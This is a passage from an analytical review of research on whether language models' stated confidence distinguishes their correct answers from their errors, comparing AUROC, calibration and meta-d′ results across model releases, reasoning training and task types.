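Results for the three sizes of GPT-5.4 also don't support the simple view that more capable models discriminate better. On GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5.4 mini and nano* gives scores of 93.0% for the full model, 88.0% for mini and 82.8% for nano. In the Atlas, the full model was again more accurate than mini (89.5% against 81.9%), but their AUROCs were nearly equal. Only nano, the least capable, had clearly worse discrimination.

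### Reasoning and developer as other explanations

The GPT-oss models, which OpenAI describes as reasoning models, could have done so well because they reasoned more before answering. The Atlas prompt didn't ask for step-by-step reasoning, so how much a model reasoned depended on its design and default settings. GPT-5.4's confidence was least informative on formal reasoning questions, where working through the steps should help most. Its AUROC on them was 0.539, close to chance, and they accounted for 41 of its 157 errors.

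Other developers' models show a similar difference. DeepSeek's R1, whose responses include its reasoning, had a higher AUROC than the later V3.1 and V3.2. The "Thinking" version of Alibaba's Qwen3 Next 80B had an AUROC of 0.745, compared with 0.637 for the "Instruct" version. The Thinking version was also more accurate (93.1% against 85.6%), so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of reasoning on discrimination. Still, the AUROC gap between these two versions is larger than the gap between Opus 4.1 and 4.5.

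The developer seems to matter as well. The average AUROC was 0.777 for Anthropic's models, 0.740 for DeepSeek's, 0.695 for OpenAI's, 0.693 for Google's Gemini family, 0.669 for Qwen and 0.573 for Google's Gemma family. Zhipu's only model scored 0.697 in its original run. These averages mix models of different ages and sizes, but release date cannot explain all the variation. Opus 4.1 and the GPT-oss models came out on the same day, and their AUROCs differ by about as much as those of Opus 4.1 and Opus 4.5.

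Cacioli tested one benchmark with one prompt, and AUROC from a separate test that asked models to keep or withdraw their answers did not predict AUROC in the Atlas. The Atlas also doesn't cover the latest models. Its newest Claude model is Opus 4.7, but Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5.2 on 9 November 2026 (*Claude Platform release notes*, 2026). A change in training since April could have produced another improvement in discrimination like the one from Opus 4.1 to 4.5, or a decline.

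### Confidence in detecting AI-generated portraits

More recently, *Frontier vision—language models have overtaken young adults at detecting AI-generated portraits* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2026) used a different kind of task to test 19 models that accept both images and text. The models judged 198 portraits, 66 of them real photographs and 132 AI-generated versions of the same people. Before each judgment, the model saw four labelled examples. It then had to answer "REAL" or "AI", state a confidence from 0 to 100 and give a one-sentence reason.

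Kim and colleagues tested 14 models on 22 and 23 June 2026 and five more on 20 July. For each model, they subtracted the average confidence on wrong judgments from the average confidence on correct ones. In the June group, this gap ranged from −4.1 to +7.8 points and was within two points of zero for most models. A negative gap means the model was more confident, on average, when it was wrong.

Three of the July models had larger gaps than any June model. The gap was 8.5 points for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, 9.3 for Claude Fable 5 and 12.4 for GPT-5.6 Luna, the cheapest of the three GPT-5.6 models. Kim and colleagues conclude that metacognition "is improving with the frontier".

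The evidence for a trend is weaker than that conclusion suggests. The researchers grouped the models by test date, not release date. The June group included models that were already several months old, such as GPT-5.4, and Anthropic published its system card for Claude Fable 5, a "July" model, on 9 June. The June group also covered eight developers and included small and inexpensive models, while the July group consisted of five new models from three developers. A difference between the groups could therefore reflect which models the researchers chose.

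The improvement also coincides with higher accuracy. With real and AI-generated portraits weighted equally, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 92.8% and the best June model 87.1%. As in most comparisons of flagship models, a larger confidence gap could come from greater capability as easily as from a newer release.

The size of the gap depends on how much of the scale a model uses, so it doesn't measure discrimination in the way AUROC does. The model in the earlier example, which gives 100% to every correct answer and 99% to every wrong one, separates them perfectly with a gap of only one point. Another model with an average gap of ten points could still rank many wrong answers above correct ones. A rise from 7.8 to 9.3 points therefore doesn't show that the newer model ranks its answers better.

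The July gaps are also based on few errors. Claude Fable 5 made 15, all of them real photographs that it judged to be AI-generated, and GPT-5.6 Sol made 18. The confidence figures come from a single set of labelled examples. When Kim and colleagues repeated the test with five other sets, GPT-5.5's accuracy varied from 72.3% to 89.0%.

Comparing models from one developer removes some of these differences, but it shows little sign of a trend. Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the largest gap of the June models, only 1.5 points smaller than Claude Fable 5's. Claude Opus 4.8 had a smaller gap than Sonnet 4.6 and was 22.7 points less accurate, although it is newer and was Anthropic's flagship in the June group.

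## The view that neither capability nor release date is a reliable guide

If discrimination reliably improved with capability or release date, most developers' models should show the improvement on most kinds of task. But in individual comparisons, GPT-5.4 scored below the older GPT-oss models, and GPT-4.1 nano scored above the larger GPT-4.1 mini on diagnostic cases. Researchers who have looked for a general trend have found it for some developers or benchmarks but not others. Some argue that how a developer trains a model matters more, especially whether the model learns to reason at length before it answers.

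### Predicting success before a programming task

Barkan and colleagues expected newer and more capable models to be much better at predicting their own success. Their first experiment used BigCodeBench, which has 1,140 Python programming tasks. For each task, the researchers told the model not to solve it, warned that a later failure would be very costly, and asked for the likelihood of success as a percentage. The model then attempted the task separately.

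Barkan and colleagues ranked the models within Meta's Llama, OpenAI's GPT and Anthropic's Claude families by composite capability score. Every model overestimated its success rate, though most discriminated better than chance. In the Llama and GPT families, neither overconfidence nor AUROC showed a trend as capability increased. In the Claude family, overconfidence fell with every step up in capability and AUROC tended to rise.

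Most Claude models had a lower AUROC than several Llama and GPT models, even though the Claude results seem to support the capability view. An upward trend within one family therefore doesn't show that its latest model discriminates better than a competitor's. Developers also ranked differently in the Atlas, where Anthropic's models had the highest average AUROC. Cacioli used different questions and mostly later models, and asked for confidence together with the answer, so the change in ranking has several possible causes.

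Supporters of the capability view can reply that each family contains only a few models, so other differences between them could easily hide a moderate trend. The strong correlation in the 2024 tests by Plaut and colleagues came from 14 models, some so weak that their confidence was almost useless. The programming results are also indirect evidence about release dates, because Barkan and colleagues ordered the models by capability.

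Barkan and colleagues also set the reasoning allowance to zero for the newest models, GPT-5.1, Claude Opus 4 and the Claude Sonnet models from 3.7 to 4.5. These models can reason in hidden text before they respond, so they could have solved the whole task first and then rated a finished solution instead of making a prediction. Turning reasoning off made the comparison with older models fairer, but the results may not hold when reasoning is switched on.

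### Choosing which tasks to attempt

A second experiment tested whether models could learn from their own successes and failures. Barkan and colleagues offered each model a series of nine contracts to solve BigCodeBench tasks. The model could accept or decline each one, earning $1 for a correct solution and losing $1 for a wrong one. It saw the result of each contract it accepted before being offered the next.

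The researchers built 512 series of contracts from 271 tasks that all the original models had solved and 193 that all of them had failed. Half of all contracts were within the models' ability, though the researchers adjusted the selection slightly for GPT-5.1 and Sonnet 4.5, which came out later. A model that accepted every contract would break even on average, while one with perfect foresight would earn an average of 50 cents per contract. Since every model faced the same balance of solvable and unsolvable tasks, differences in accuracy can't explain differences in profit.

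The profits of GPT-4.5 and the Claude Sonnet models rose sharply over the nine contracts, but their AUROC rose only slightly. In the clearest case, Claude Sonnet 3.5's AUROC did not improve, but the model was accepting only about half of the offers by the fifth contract. GPT-4.1's AUROC improved a little, but the model barely changed how many contracts it accepted, and its profit stayed near zero.

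The gain therefore came mostly from a better threshold for accepting contracts rather than a better ranking of tasks. Sonnet 3.5 already had some information about which tasks it would fail, and it began to use it once it became more cautious. More capable models tended to learn more from experience, but Claude Opus 4 did worse than all the Sonnet models.

### Confidence during longer tasks

The third experiment used SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 tasks in which a model has to fix a reported problem in existing software. The model could make up to 70 tool calls, such as running a command. After each call it estimated how likely it was to succeed, and it gave a final estimate after submitting its work. The experiment tested ten configurations, five from OpenAI and five from Anthropic, including GPT-5.1 both with and without reasoning.

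Seeing more of the problem as they worked did not consistently improve the models' confidence estimates. AUROC was significantly higher after submission than after the first tool call in only four of the ten configurations: GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o1 and GPT-5.1 without reasoning. The Sonnet models' AUROC rose early in the tasks and then fell below its starting level. Their confidence rose quickly on tasks they would go on to solve, but it also rose gradually on tasks they would fail, which reduced the separation between the two. Several Sonnet models recovered some of the loss when they assessed their submitted work in response to the final prompt.

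Models that solved more of the tasks typically did not have a higher AUROC. GPT-4o, the weakest model, was the only one whose overconfidence fell substantially during the tasks.

Barkan and colleagues also expected reasoning to help, but the four configurations with reasoning did no better than the others, and sometimes did worse. GPT-5.1 offers the closest comparison because it was tested both with and without reasoning. Without reasoning, its AUROC rose as it worked, but with a medium level of reasoning, it was the only OpenAI configuration whose AUROC did not rise.

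### Two years of AI agents

In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, a peer-reviewed conference paper, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested 15 models released over a longer period, from Claude 3 Haiku (March 2024) to Gemini 3.5 Flash (May 2026). The models came from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, and the researchers tested them as agents, meaning systems that use tools to complete a task. GPT-5.2 counts twice because they ran it with and without reasoning.

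The agents worked on two benchmarks. GAIA has 165 questions that require steps such as searching the web, reading files and running code. τ-bench simulates customer service, and the researchers used 26 of its 50 airline tasks because earlier work had found errors in the other 24. Each agent attempted every task five times. After each attempt, the researchers prompted it to consider its work and rate its confidence in the result from 0 to 100.

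Calibration improved noticeably in recent models, particularly Anthropic's. Discrimination also generally improved on τ-bench, but not on GAIA, where some of the newest models did worse than earlier ones. Rabanser and colleagues conclude that on GAIA, models have become better at estimating how often they succeed overall, but not at predicting which tasks they will fail.

Rabanser and colleagues also calculated how accuracy changes when a user accepts only the results with the highest confidence. On GAIA, the benefit was modest for most models. Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, all released in 2025, had the best results. None of the four models from 2026 was in the top three, and the researchers classed Gemini 2.5 Flash as "efficient", meaning optimised for speed and cost.

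On τ-bench, selecting results by confidence was no better than selecting them at random for most models, and it gave a modest benefit only for Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.7. The improvement on this benchmark therefore started from a very low level, and in practice it would help only users of these two models. The test also used only 26 tasks, so an agent that completes 20 of them leaves just six failures on which to test its confidence.

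Rabanser and colleagues suggest that τ-bench gives agents more clues than GAIA about whether they have succeeded. It offers a limited set of actions, and the simulated customer's replies may reveal that something has gone wrong. On GAIA, an agent might find a plausible but false answer on the web and receive no such warning. If this explanation is right, part of what looks like a model's ability to recognise its errors comes from the task.

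Another problem is that the paper's AUROC formula gives no credit for tied pairs, which normally count half. Suppose an agent gives three successes a confidence of 95 and two failures confidences of 95 and 60. Of the six success-failure pairs, three are in the right order and three are tied. The standard AUROC is 0.75, but the printed formula gives 0.5, which would normally mean the confidence was uninformative. An agent that always answered 95 would score 0 instead of 0.5.

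The printed formula gives no credit for tied pairs, which lowers a score by half the share of pairs that are tied. If Rabanser and colleagues calculated their results this way, models that repeat the same few confidence scores would look worse than they are, and a newer model could appear to decline just because it repeated scores more often. The error may exist only in print, since standard AUROC software gives ties half credit. The finding that confidence was of little use on τ-bench doesn't depend on the formula, because the test of accepting only confident results also supports it.

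Errors in a benchmark's answers can also distort the comparison. When Rabanser and colleagues removed the 24 faulty τ-bench tasks, the agents' confidence looked considerably better, especially in calibration. An agent that solves a task correctly but is marked wrong because of an error in the answer key looks overconfident. This matters most for very capable models, because faulty questions make up a larger share of their apparent errors.

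### Guessing a writer's age

*Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?*, an October 2026 preprint by independent researcher Brianne Lee, gives a more extreme example of uninformative confidence. Three people aged 17, 28 and 45 wrote short answers to a question about happiness. Lee asked six models to match each text to its writer's age and gender and to state their confidence in each match. The texts defy stereotypes, since the youngest writer's is the most formal and the oldest writer's is casual and about hockey.

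The table shows each model's accuracy and average confidence when the prompt gave no information about where the texts came from. The last column gives the correlation between confidence and correctness across four versions of the prompt. A negative correlation means the model tended to be more confident when it was wrong.

| Model | Accuracy | Average confidence | Correlation of confidence with correctness |
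|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 94% | 67% | +0.12 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 76% | 87% | −0.14 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 63% | 64% | −0.02 |
| Grok 4.5 | 35% | 73% | −0.21 |
| GPT-4o (2024) | 25% | 86% | −0.27 |
| DeepSeek V4 | 23% | 88% | +0.02 |

Three models were more confident when wrong than when right, but only two of them, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Grok 4.5, are recent. Gemini was also the second most accurate model. The correlations for GPT-5.6 Sol and DeepSeek V4 are too close to zero to show a relationship.

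From GPT-4o to GPT-5.6 Sol, average confidence fell by 22 points and accuracy rose by 38, so the newer model's confidence nearly matches its accuracy overall. But its confidence still doesn't indicate which of its matches are wrong. GPT-5.6 Sol also declined to answer in 15 sessions, which GPT-4o never did. Lee suggests that OpenAI may have deliberately trained the newer model to be more cautious. She points to DeepSeek V4, which had the lowest accuracy and the highest confidence, as evidence that such progress depends on the developer and isn't automatic in newer models.

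The study can't show how common this behaviour is. Its 1,081 sessions reuse the same three texts, so a negative correlation may only mean that a model repeatedly and confidently misread one of them. The matches within a session also depend on one another, because a model that assigns one text to the wrong writer must make at least one other mistake, so the correlations are less certain than the number of responses suggests. The results show that a recent model's confidence can be misleading on a particular task, but they are weak evidence about newer models in general.

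### The effect of training models to reason

Comparing versions of the same model is a better way to test whether training matters. Developers usually begin with a base model, which has learned to predict text, and train it further to follow instructions. They can also train it to reason at length, including trying other approaches and going back over earlier steps. If two versions of one base model differ in discrimination, their original training can't be the reason.

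Yoon, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Models Better Express Their Confidence*, compared six reasoning models with ordinary models built from the same or closely related base models. All had about 32 billion parameters. They gave every model 1,000 questions from each of six datasets and asked it to reason about the answer, then about its confidence, and finally to choose one of ten confidence bands.

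The reasoning model had a better ECE, Brier score and AUROC in 33 of 36 comparisons, and a lower AUROC in the other three. The table gives the AUROCs for five of the reasoning models and lists each ordinary model above the reasoning models compared with it. SuperGPQA and MMLU-Pro are sets of difficult multiple-choice questions, while TriviaQA and NonambigQA consist of factual questions without answer options.

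| Model | TriviaQA | NonambigQA | SuperGPQA, maths | SuperGPQA, other | MMLU-Pro, maths | MMLU-Pro, other |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 (ordinary) | 0.769 | 0.720 | 0.621 | 0.522 | 0.806 | 0.636 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen | 0.782 | 0.749 | 0.677 | 0.537 | 0.842 | 0.654 |
| OR1-Preview | 0.795 | 0.759 | 0.647 | 0.593 | 0.824 | 0.679 |
| QwQ | 0.807 | 0.757 | 0.664 | 0.581 | 0.871 | 0.687 |
| GLM-4 (ordinary) | 0.675 | 0.643 | 0.681 | 0.516 | 0.794 | 0.626 |
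| GLM-Z1 | 0.777 | 0.721 | 0.633 | 0.572 | 0.783 | 0.648 |
| EXAONE-3.5 (ordinary) | 0.749 | 0.721 | 0.590 | 0.567 | 0.676 | 0.590 |
| EXAONE-Deep | 0.763 | 0.743 | 0.645 | 0.542 | 0.776 | 0.648 |

The sixth reasoning model is Qwen3 in its reasoning mode. The paper reports exactly the same results for it as for QwQ on every dataset. Two different models are very unlikely to produce identical results, so the researchers may have entered one set twice. Without Qwen3, the reasoning model has the higher AUROC in 27 of 30 comparisons.

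Most of these gains are modest, with a median of about 0.04. Calibration often improved much more. On TriviaQA, R1-Distill-Qwen's ECE was about a third of the ordinary model's (0.042 against 0.129), but its AUROC was only 0.013 higher. The headline figure of 33 out of 36 is therefore evidence that the benefit is consistent, not that it is large for discrimination.

Greater accuracy doesn't fully explain the benefit. GLM-Z1 answered fewer NonambigQA questions correctly than the ordinary GLM-4 (57% versus 64%), but its AUROC was 0.078 higher. This is strong evidence that informative confidence is not just a by-product of accuracy.

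Yoon and colleagues attribute the three exceptions to the multiple-choice format. The ordinary models tended to give 95% confidence when the answer they had worked out was among the options, and to choose the nearest option and give 85% when it wasn't. The researchers call the resulting advantage in AUROC unearned, but a user can still take the lower number as a sign that something may be wrong. The advantage would disappear on open-ended questions, where a model has no options to check its answer against.

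To find out why reasoning helped, the researchers interrupted models' reasoning at various points and asked for an answer and a confidence level. The reasoning models' confidence became steadily more accurate as they continued, but the ordinary models' did not. Confidence became less accurate when the researchers removed behaviours such as exploring alternatives from the reasoning. Asking models to reason specifically about their confidence helped only a little.

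Ordinary models also improved when the prompt included examples of this kind of reasoning. The benefit therefore seems to come from the reasoning a model does while answering, and training matters largely because it makes the model reason this way. If so, the same model could be good or bad at telling its right answers from its wrong ones, depending on its settings.

*Reasoning Models Better Express Their Confidence* appeared at NeurIPS, a peer-reviewed machine-learning conference. Its comparisons of matched reasoning and non-reasoning models are better evidence about the effect of reasoning than comparisons of unrelated commercial models. But its main results come from models of a single size, and most of the largest commercial models are not available in matched pairs.

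### Reasoning helps on some tasks more than others

Zeng, Xuan and colleagues (2025), in *Thinking Out Loud*, compared two ways of teaching a model to reason. One trains the model to imitate a stronger model's written reasoning. The other, reinforcement learning, rewards the model for good results on practice problems. They tested an ordinary, an imitation-trained and a reinforcement-trained model at each of two sizes, 14 and 32 billion parameters. They also compared DeepSeek-V3 with the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1, though R1 is not a direct continuation of V3.

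The benchmarks included AIME, a mathematics competition; the science questions in GPQA Diamond; SuperGPQA; and LiveBench, from which the researchers took logic puzzles. SimpleQA and FreshQA test factual knowledge. These are the AUROCs for stated confidence:

| Model | Type | AIME | LiveBench | GPQA Diamond | SuperGPQA | SimpleQA | FreshQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-14B | Ordinary | 0.670 | 0.489 | 0.637 | 0.597 | 0.622 | 0.726 |
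| R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | Imitation | 0.847 | 0.766 | 0.737 | 0.633 | 0.613 | 0.754 |
| DeepCoder-14B | Reinforcement | 0.873 | 0.797 | 0.779 | 0.627 | 0.632 | 0.738 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | Ordinary | 0.695 | 0.556 | 0.603 | 0.644 | 0.615 | 0.732 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | Imitation | 0.813 | 0.777 | 0.798 | 0.659 | 0.611 | 0.769 |
| Skywork-32B | Reinforcement | 0.928 | 0.876 | 0.790 | 0.665 | 0.615 | 0.789 |
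| DeepSeek-V3 | Ordinary | 0.798 | 0.696 | 0.719 | 0.645 | 0.695 | 0.740 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | Reinforcement | 0.942 | 0.908 | 0.793 | 0.657 | 0.705 | 0.767 |

The gains were large on the mathematics problems and logic puzzles. On the puzzles, the ordinary Qwen models were near chance, while both reinforcement-trained models built on them scored about 0.8 or more. However, accuracy also rose steeply on the same tasks. Qwen2.5-32B solved 9.7% of the AIME problems, and R1-Distill-Qwen-32B solved 65.7%. Better discrimination therefore can't be separated from greater capability in these results.

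The results on SuperGPQA and FreshQA count against a simple link between a model's accuracy and how well it distinguishes its right answers from its wrong ones, measured by AUROC. On SuperGPQA, DeepSeek-R1 answered 60.3% of questions correctly and DeepSeek-V3 39.3%, but their AUROCs differed by just 0.012. On FreshQA, Skywork-32B was only one percentage point more accurate than Qwen2.5-32B, but its AUROC was 0.057 higher.

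On SimpleQA, reasoning made almost no difference to AUROC, and the smaller models' calibration mostly got worse. The ECE was 0.625 for the ordinary 14-billion-parameter model and 0.719 for the imitation-trained one. At 32 billion parameters, it was 0.623 for the ordinary model, 0.702 for the imitation-trained one and 0.624 for the reinforcement-trained one. Calibration improved between the DeepSeek models, with an ECE of 0.515 for V3 and 0.324 for R1.

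The smaller reasoning models also declined far fewer questions than the ordinary model, Qwen2.5-32B. Across SimpleQA and FreshQA, Qwen2.5-32B declined 2,492 questions, compared with 76 for R1-Distill-Qwen-32B and 63 for Skywork-32B. When the reasoning models attempted questions that Qwen2.5-32B had declined, they answered fewer than 4% correctly, so Qwen2.5-32B was nearly always right to decline them.

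The AUROCs don't reflect this loss, because Zeng and colleagues excluded declined questions from their measures of confidence. Two models with equal AUROCs can differ greatly in usefulness if one declines the questions it can't answer and the other guesses. Training a model to reason can make its confidence more reliable on problems it can work through, but it may also make the model less likely to decline factual questions it can't answer.

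### Why the findings on reasoning differ

The first experiment by Barkan and colleagues is easy to reconcile with these studies, even though the findings seem to conflict. The models ran with reasoning switched off, so they could not benefit from the process that Yoon and colleagues credit for better confidence estimates. They also had to give their confidence before answering.

The SWE-bench results are harder to explain. Reasoning was on in four of the configurations, and the models also stated their confidence after submitting their work. One possible explanation is that most of the comparisons involved models that differed in much more than reasoning. This doesn't apply to GPT-5.1, where reasoning still failed to help.

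The type of task is a more likely explanation. A model can check the answer to a mathematics problem by solving it a second way, but it may not be able to foresee every test that its changes to a large piece of software have to pass. A model working on SWE-bench also takes many steps, runs programs and sees the results even without hidden reasoning, so extra reasoning may add little. Reasoning may not help much with an obscure fact either, because a model that never learned the fact has nothing to check its answer against.

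The agent results also suggest that the benefit of reasoning depends on the task. Rabanser and colleagues found that reasoning models were generally more reliable than other models, but the Brier scores for their confidence on GAIA were not significantly better. Testing matched pairs such as GLM-4 and GLM-Z1 on long tasks would show whether the type of task explains the difference.

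## How differences in accuracy distort the comparison

Researchers calculate a model's AUROC by pairing its correct answers with its own errors. Two models get different questions wrong on the same test, so their AUROCs come from different sets of pairs. In the data Cacioli collected for the Atlas, Claude Opus 4.1 missed 86 questions and Opus 4.7 missed 80, but only 49 of these were the same. Opus 4.7 correctly answered the other 37 that Opus 4.1 missed, and Opus 4.1 correctly answered the other 31 that Opus 4.7 missed.

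Ashukha, Molchanov and colleagues (2020) raised this objection about image classifiers in *Pitfalls of In-Domain Uncertainty Estimation and Ensembling in Deep Learning*. They argue that AUROCs are not directly comparable between models, because each model's confidence is used to separate a different set of correct and incorrect answers. They accept such comparisons when the labels are the same for every model. For example, if the task is to recognise images unlike those used in training, an image unfamiliar to one model is usually unfamiliar to all of them.

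Despite this objection, AUROC is still useful for choosing a model. Someone who uses Opus 4.7 has to find Opus 4.7's errors, and AUROC measures how well the model's confidence helps with that. But the objection weakens the claim that a model with a higher AUROC is better at monitoring itself, because that model's errors may be easier to spot.

A researcher could give both models the same labels by keeping only the questions that both got right or both got wrong. For Opus 4.1 and 4.7, this would leave 1,431 of 1,499 questions. But it would discard every error that the newer model fixed and every new error that it made, and a comparison of releases should take those changes into account.

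### Why higher accuracy can raise AUROC

Signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study decisions based on unreliable evidence, shows how higher accuracy alone can raise AUROC. Suppose an observer has to choose between two equally common answers, A and B. For each question, the observer receives a numerical signal drawn from a normal distribution with a variance of 1 and a mean of +*m* when B is correct or −*m* when A is correct. The observer answers B if the signal is positive and A if it is negative, and is more confident the further the signal is from zero.

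The distance between the two averages, measured in standard deviations of the noise, is called *d′* ("d-prime") and here equals 2*m*. A larger *d′* means the observer has better evidence and makes fewer errors. The observer's accuracy is Φ(*m*), where Φ(*z*) is the probability that a normal variable with mean 0 and variance 1 is below *z*.

Because A and B are mirror images, it is enough to consider questions whose correct answer is B. Let *X* and *Y* be the signals for two such questions. If *X* is positive and *Y* is negative, the observer gets the first question right, with confidence *X*, and the second wrong, with confidence −*Y*. The wrong answer has the higher confidence when −*Y* is greater than *X*, or in other words when *X* + *Y* is below zero. The AUROC is therefore

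$$\text{AUROC}=1-\frac{P(X>0,\;X+Y<0)}{\Phi(m)\,\Phi(-m)}$$

The denominator is the probability that the first answer is right and the second is wrong. The numerator is the probability that this happens and the wrong answer has the higher confidence.

The sum *X* + *Y* has a mean of 2*m* and a variance of 2, so it is negative with probability Φ(−√2 *m*). This can happen because both signals are negative, which has probability Φ(−*m*)², or because one is positive and the other is more strongly negative. Either signal is equally likely to be the positive one, so

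$$P(X>0,\;X+Y<0)=\tfrac{1}{2}\left[\Phi(-\sqrt{2}\,m)-\Phi(-m)^2\right]$$

For *d′* = 1, *m* is 0.5 and this probability is ½ × (0.2398 − 0.0952) = 0.0723. Dividing by 0.6915 × 0.3085 gives 0.339, so the AUROC is 0.66. For *d′* = 3, the same steps give an AUROC of 0.90.

| *d′* | Accuracy | Average confidence when right | Average confidence when wrong | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 69% | 1.01 | 0.64 | 0.66 |
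| 2 | 84% | 1.29 | 0.53 | 0.80 |
| 3 | 93% | 1.64 | 0.44 | 0.90 |

The observer monitors its answers equally well in every row, because its confidence always uses all the information in the signal. AUROC rises because, with better evidence, most of the remaining errors have low confidence. When the average signal is far from zero, only unusually large noise can push a signal to the wrong side, and that signal seldom lands far enough past zero to produce high confidence.

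People show the same effect. Rahnev (2025), in *A comprehensive assessment of current methods for measuring metacognition*, analysed three sets of experiments in which a total of 970 people made two-choice judgments of varying difficulty. As the judgments became easier, AUROC rose strongly in all three sets, by an average of 2.3 standard deviations. Rahnev sees little reason to think that people become better at judging their own answers just because, for example, an image has more contrast.

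Some of the correlation that Plaut and colleagues found between accuracy and AUROC could have arisen this way. The formula also gives a rough estimate of how much accuracy could affect AUROC between releases, although the Atlas questions have four options instead of two. Accuracy rose from 78.6% for Gemma 3 27B to 93.9% for Gemma 4 31B. In the formula, the same rise would add about 0.16 to the observer's AUROC with no change in monitoring. The actual gain in AUROC between the two models was 0.206, so accuracy could account for most of it.

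For Opus 4.1 and 4.5, which were almost equally accurate, the formula predicts a gain of about 0.005, far less than the actual 0.09. Accuracy also can't explain why GPT-5.4 scored below GPT-oss-20B, since GPT-5.4 was slightly more accurate (89.5% against 88.1%).

These estimates assume that a model's confidence reflects all the available information. A model whose confidence reflects less of it would usually gain less from higher accuracy, and one that gives every answer the same confidence would gain nothing.

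### Why higher accuracy can also lower AUROC

The formula assumes that all errors come from the same kind of noise. Confident errors, such as those caused by misconceptions, break this assumption. If a more capable model avoids only the less confident errors, its AUROC can fall.

In the earlier example, the correct answers had confidences of 90, 85 and 80 and the wrong ones 95 and 60, and correcting the error at 95 raised the AUROC from 0.5 to 1. If the newer model instead corrects the error at 60 and leaves every confidence unchanged, its only remaining error has higher confidence than all four correct answers. The AUROC therefore falls from 0.5 to 0, even though the newer model answers more questions correctly.

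Adding misleading questions to the signal detection example shows how much such errors matter when they are rare. On a misleading question, the signal has its usual strength but points to the wrong answer, and the observer can't tell that anything is unusual.

| Share of misleading questions | Accuracy and AUROC at *d′* = 1 | Accuracy and AUROC at *d′* = 3 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 69%, 0.66 | 93%, 0.90 |
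| 5% | 67%, 0.64 | 89%, 0.73 |
| 10% | 65%, 0.62 | 85%, 0.65 |

The misleading questions barely affect the weaker observer because it makes many other errors. When 5% of the questions are misleading, they cause about 11% of the weaker observer's errors but 42% of the stronger observer's. The stronger observer's lead in AUROC then shrinks from 0.24 to 0.09, and it almost disappears when 10% of the questions are misleading.

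Two observers with the same accuracy can also differ in how easy their errors are to detect. *Metacognitive Information Theory* (Dayan, 2023) discusses an extreme case in which an observer either knows the answer for certain or guesses, and always knows which it is doing. At 69% accuracy, this observer would have an AUROC of 0.78, compared with 0.66 for the observer with the noisy signal. Comparing models of equal accuracy is therefore fairer, but one model's errors may still be easier to detect than another's.

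### The accuracy checks in the Atlas

Cacioli checked whether accuracy could explain why AUROC differed between subjects in the Atlas. Applied professional subjects had the highest average AUROC but the lowest average accuracy (82.8%). Across the six subject groups, the rank correlation between average accuracy and average AUROC was −0.31. Cacioli also tested whether a model's AUROC was higher in the subjects where it was more accurate. With each model's own averages subtracted, the correlation between accuracy and AUROC was 0.01.

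The checks are evidence against AUROC simply following accuracy from one subject to the next, but they don't show that accuracy has no effect. Errors in law may be easier to recognise than errors in mathematics, for instance, and this difference could hide the effect of accuracy. Many of the scores for single subjects are also based on few errors, which makes any real correlation harder to detect.

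The first check averages over all the models and the second removes the differences between them, so neither compares one model with another. Across the 33 models, using all their questions, accuracy and AUROC have a rank correlation of about 0.77. This could mean that more accurate models are better at monitoring themselves, that higher accuracy itself raises AUROC, or both. Among the 18 models with accuracy above 90%, the correlation is only about 0.39, which could be due to chance.

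### Correcting for accuracy with meta-*d′*

Psychologists designed a measure called metacognitive efficiency to separate monitoring from accuracy. It compares an observer's discrimination with the level expected from their accuracy.

First, the researcher calculates *d′* from the answers alone. In a task with two answers, A and B, this requires the share of B questions that the observer answers with B (the hit rate) and the share of A questions that it wrongly answers with B (the false-alarm rate). With *z* as the inverse of Φ,

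$$d'=z(\text{hit rate})-z(\text{false-alarm rate})$$

Next, the researcher looks at how often each level of confidence accompanies right and wrong answers, and finds the *d′* that an ideal observer would need to produce that pattern. This value is called meta-*d′*. The researcher then divides meta-*d′* by *d′*. A ratio of 1 means that the confidence ratings reflect all the information used to answer. If *d′* is 2 but the ratings are only as good as those of an ideal observer with a *d′* of 1, the ratio is 0.5. The ratio can exceed 1 if the observer gains more information after answering, for example by noticing a mistake.

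Servajean and Servajean applied this method to GPT-5, DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp and Mistral-Medium-2508. The models decided whether a phrase was positive or negative, whether a sentence came from speech or writing, and whether someone had deleted the word "the" from a sentence. The models also rated their confidence from 1 to 5. Each model judged 20,000 phrases in the first task and 10,000 sentences in each of the others, so the estimates are unusually precise.

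| Task | Model | *d′* | Meta-*d′* | Ratio | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive or negative | GPT-5 | 3.24 | 2.77 | 0.86 | 0.87 |
| Positive or negative | DeepSeek | 3.24 | 2.25 | 0.69 | 0.80 |
| Positive or negative | Mistral | 3.27 | 2.94 | 0.90 | 0.85 |
| Speech or writing | GPT-5 | 2.31 | 2.00 | 0.87 | 0.73 |
| Speech or writing | DeepSeek | 2.52 | 1.65 | 0.65 | 0.63 |
| Speech or writing | Mistral | 2.30 | 1.77 | 0.77 | 0.67 |
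| Missing word | GPT-5 | 2.84 | 2.35 | 0.83 | 0.77 |
| Missing word | DeepSeek | 1.26 | 0.89 | 0.71 | 0.57 |
| Missing word | Mistral | 1.24 | 0.86 | 0.69 | 0.55 |

The correction hardly changes how the models rank within a task. Only GPT-5 and Mistral switch places, on the first task, where the difference in their ratios could be due to chance and the difference in their AUROCs is too small to matter.

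Differences in accuracy affect how large the differences in AUROC look. On the missing-word task, GPT-5's AUROC is 0.21 higher than DeepSeek's, but its *d′* is also more than twice as large. By the formula above, ideal observers with the two models' *d′* values would have AUROCs of about 0.89 and 0.70, a gap of 0.19. Nearly all of GPT-5's lead could therefore come from its accuracy. Its ratio is still higher than DeepSeek's (0.83 against 0.71), but Servajean and Servajean consider the evidence inconclusive on whether that difference is large enough to matter.

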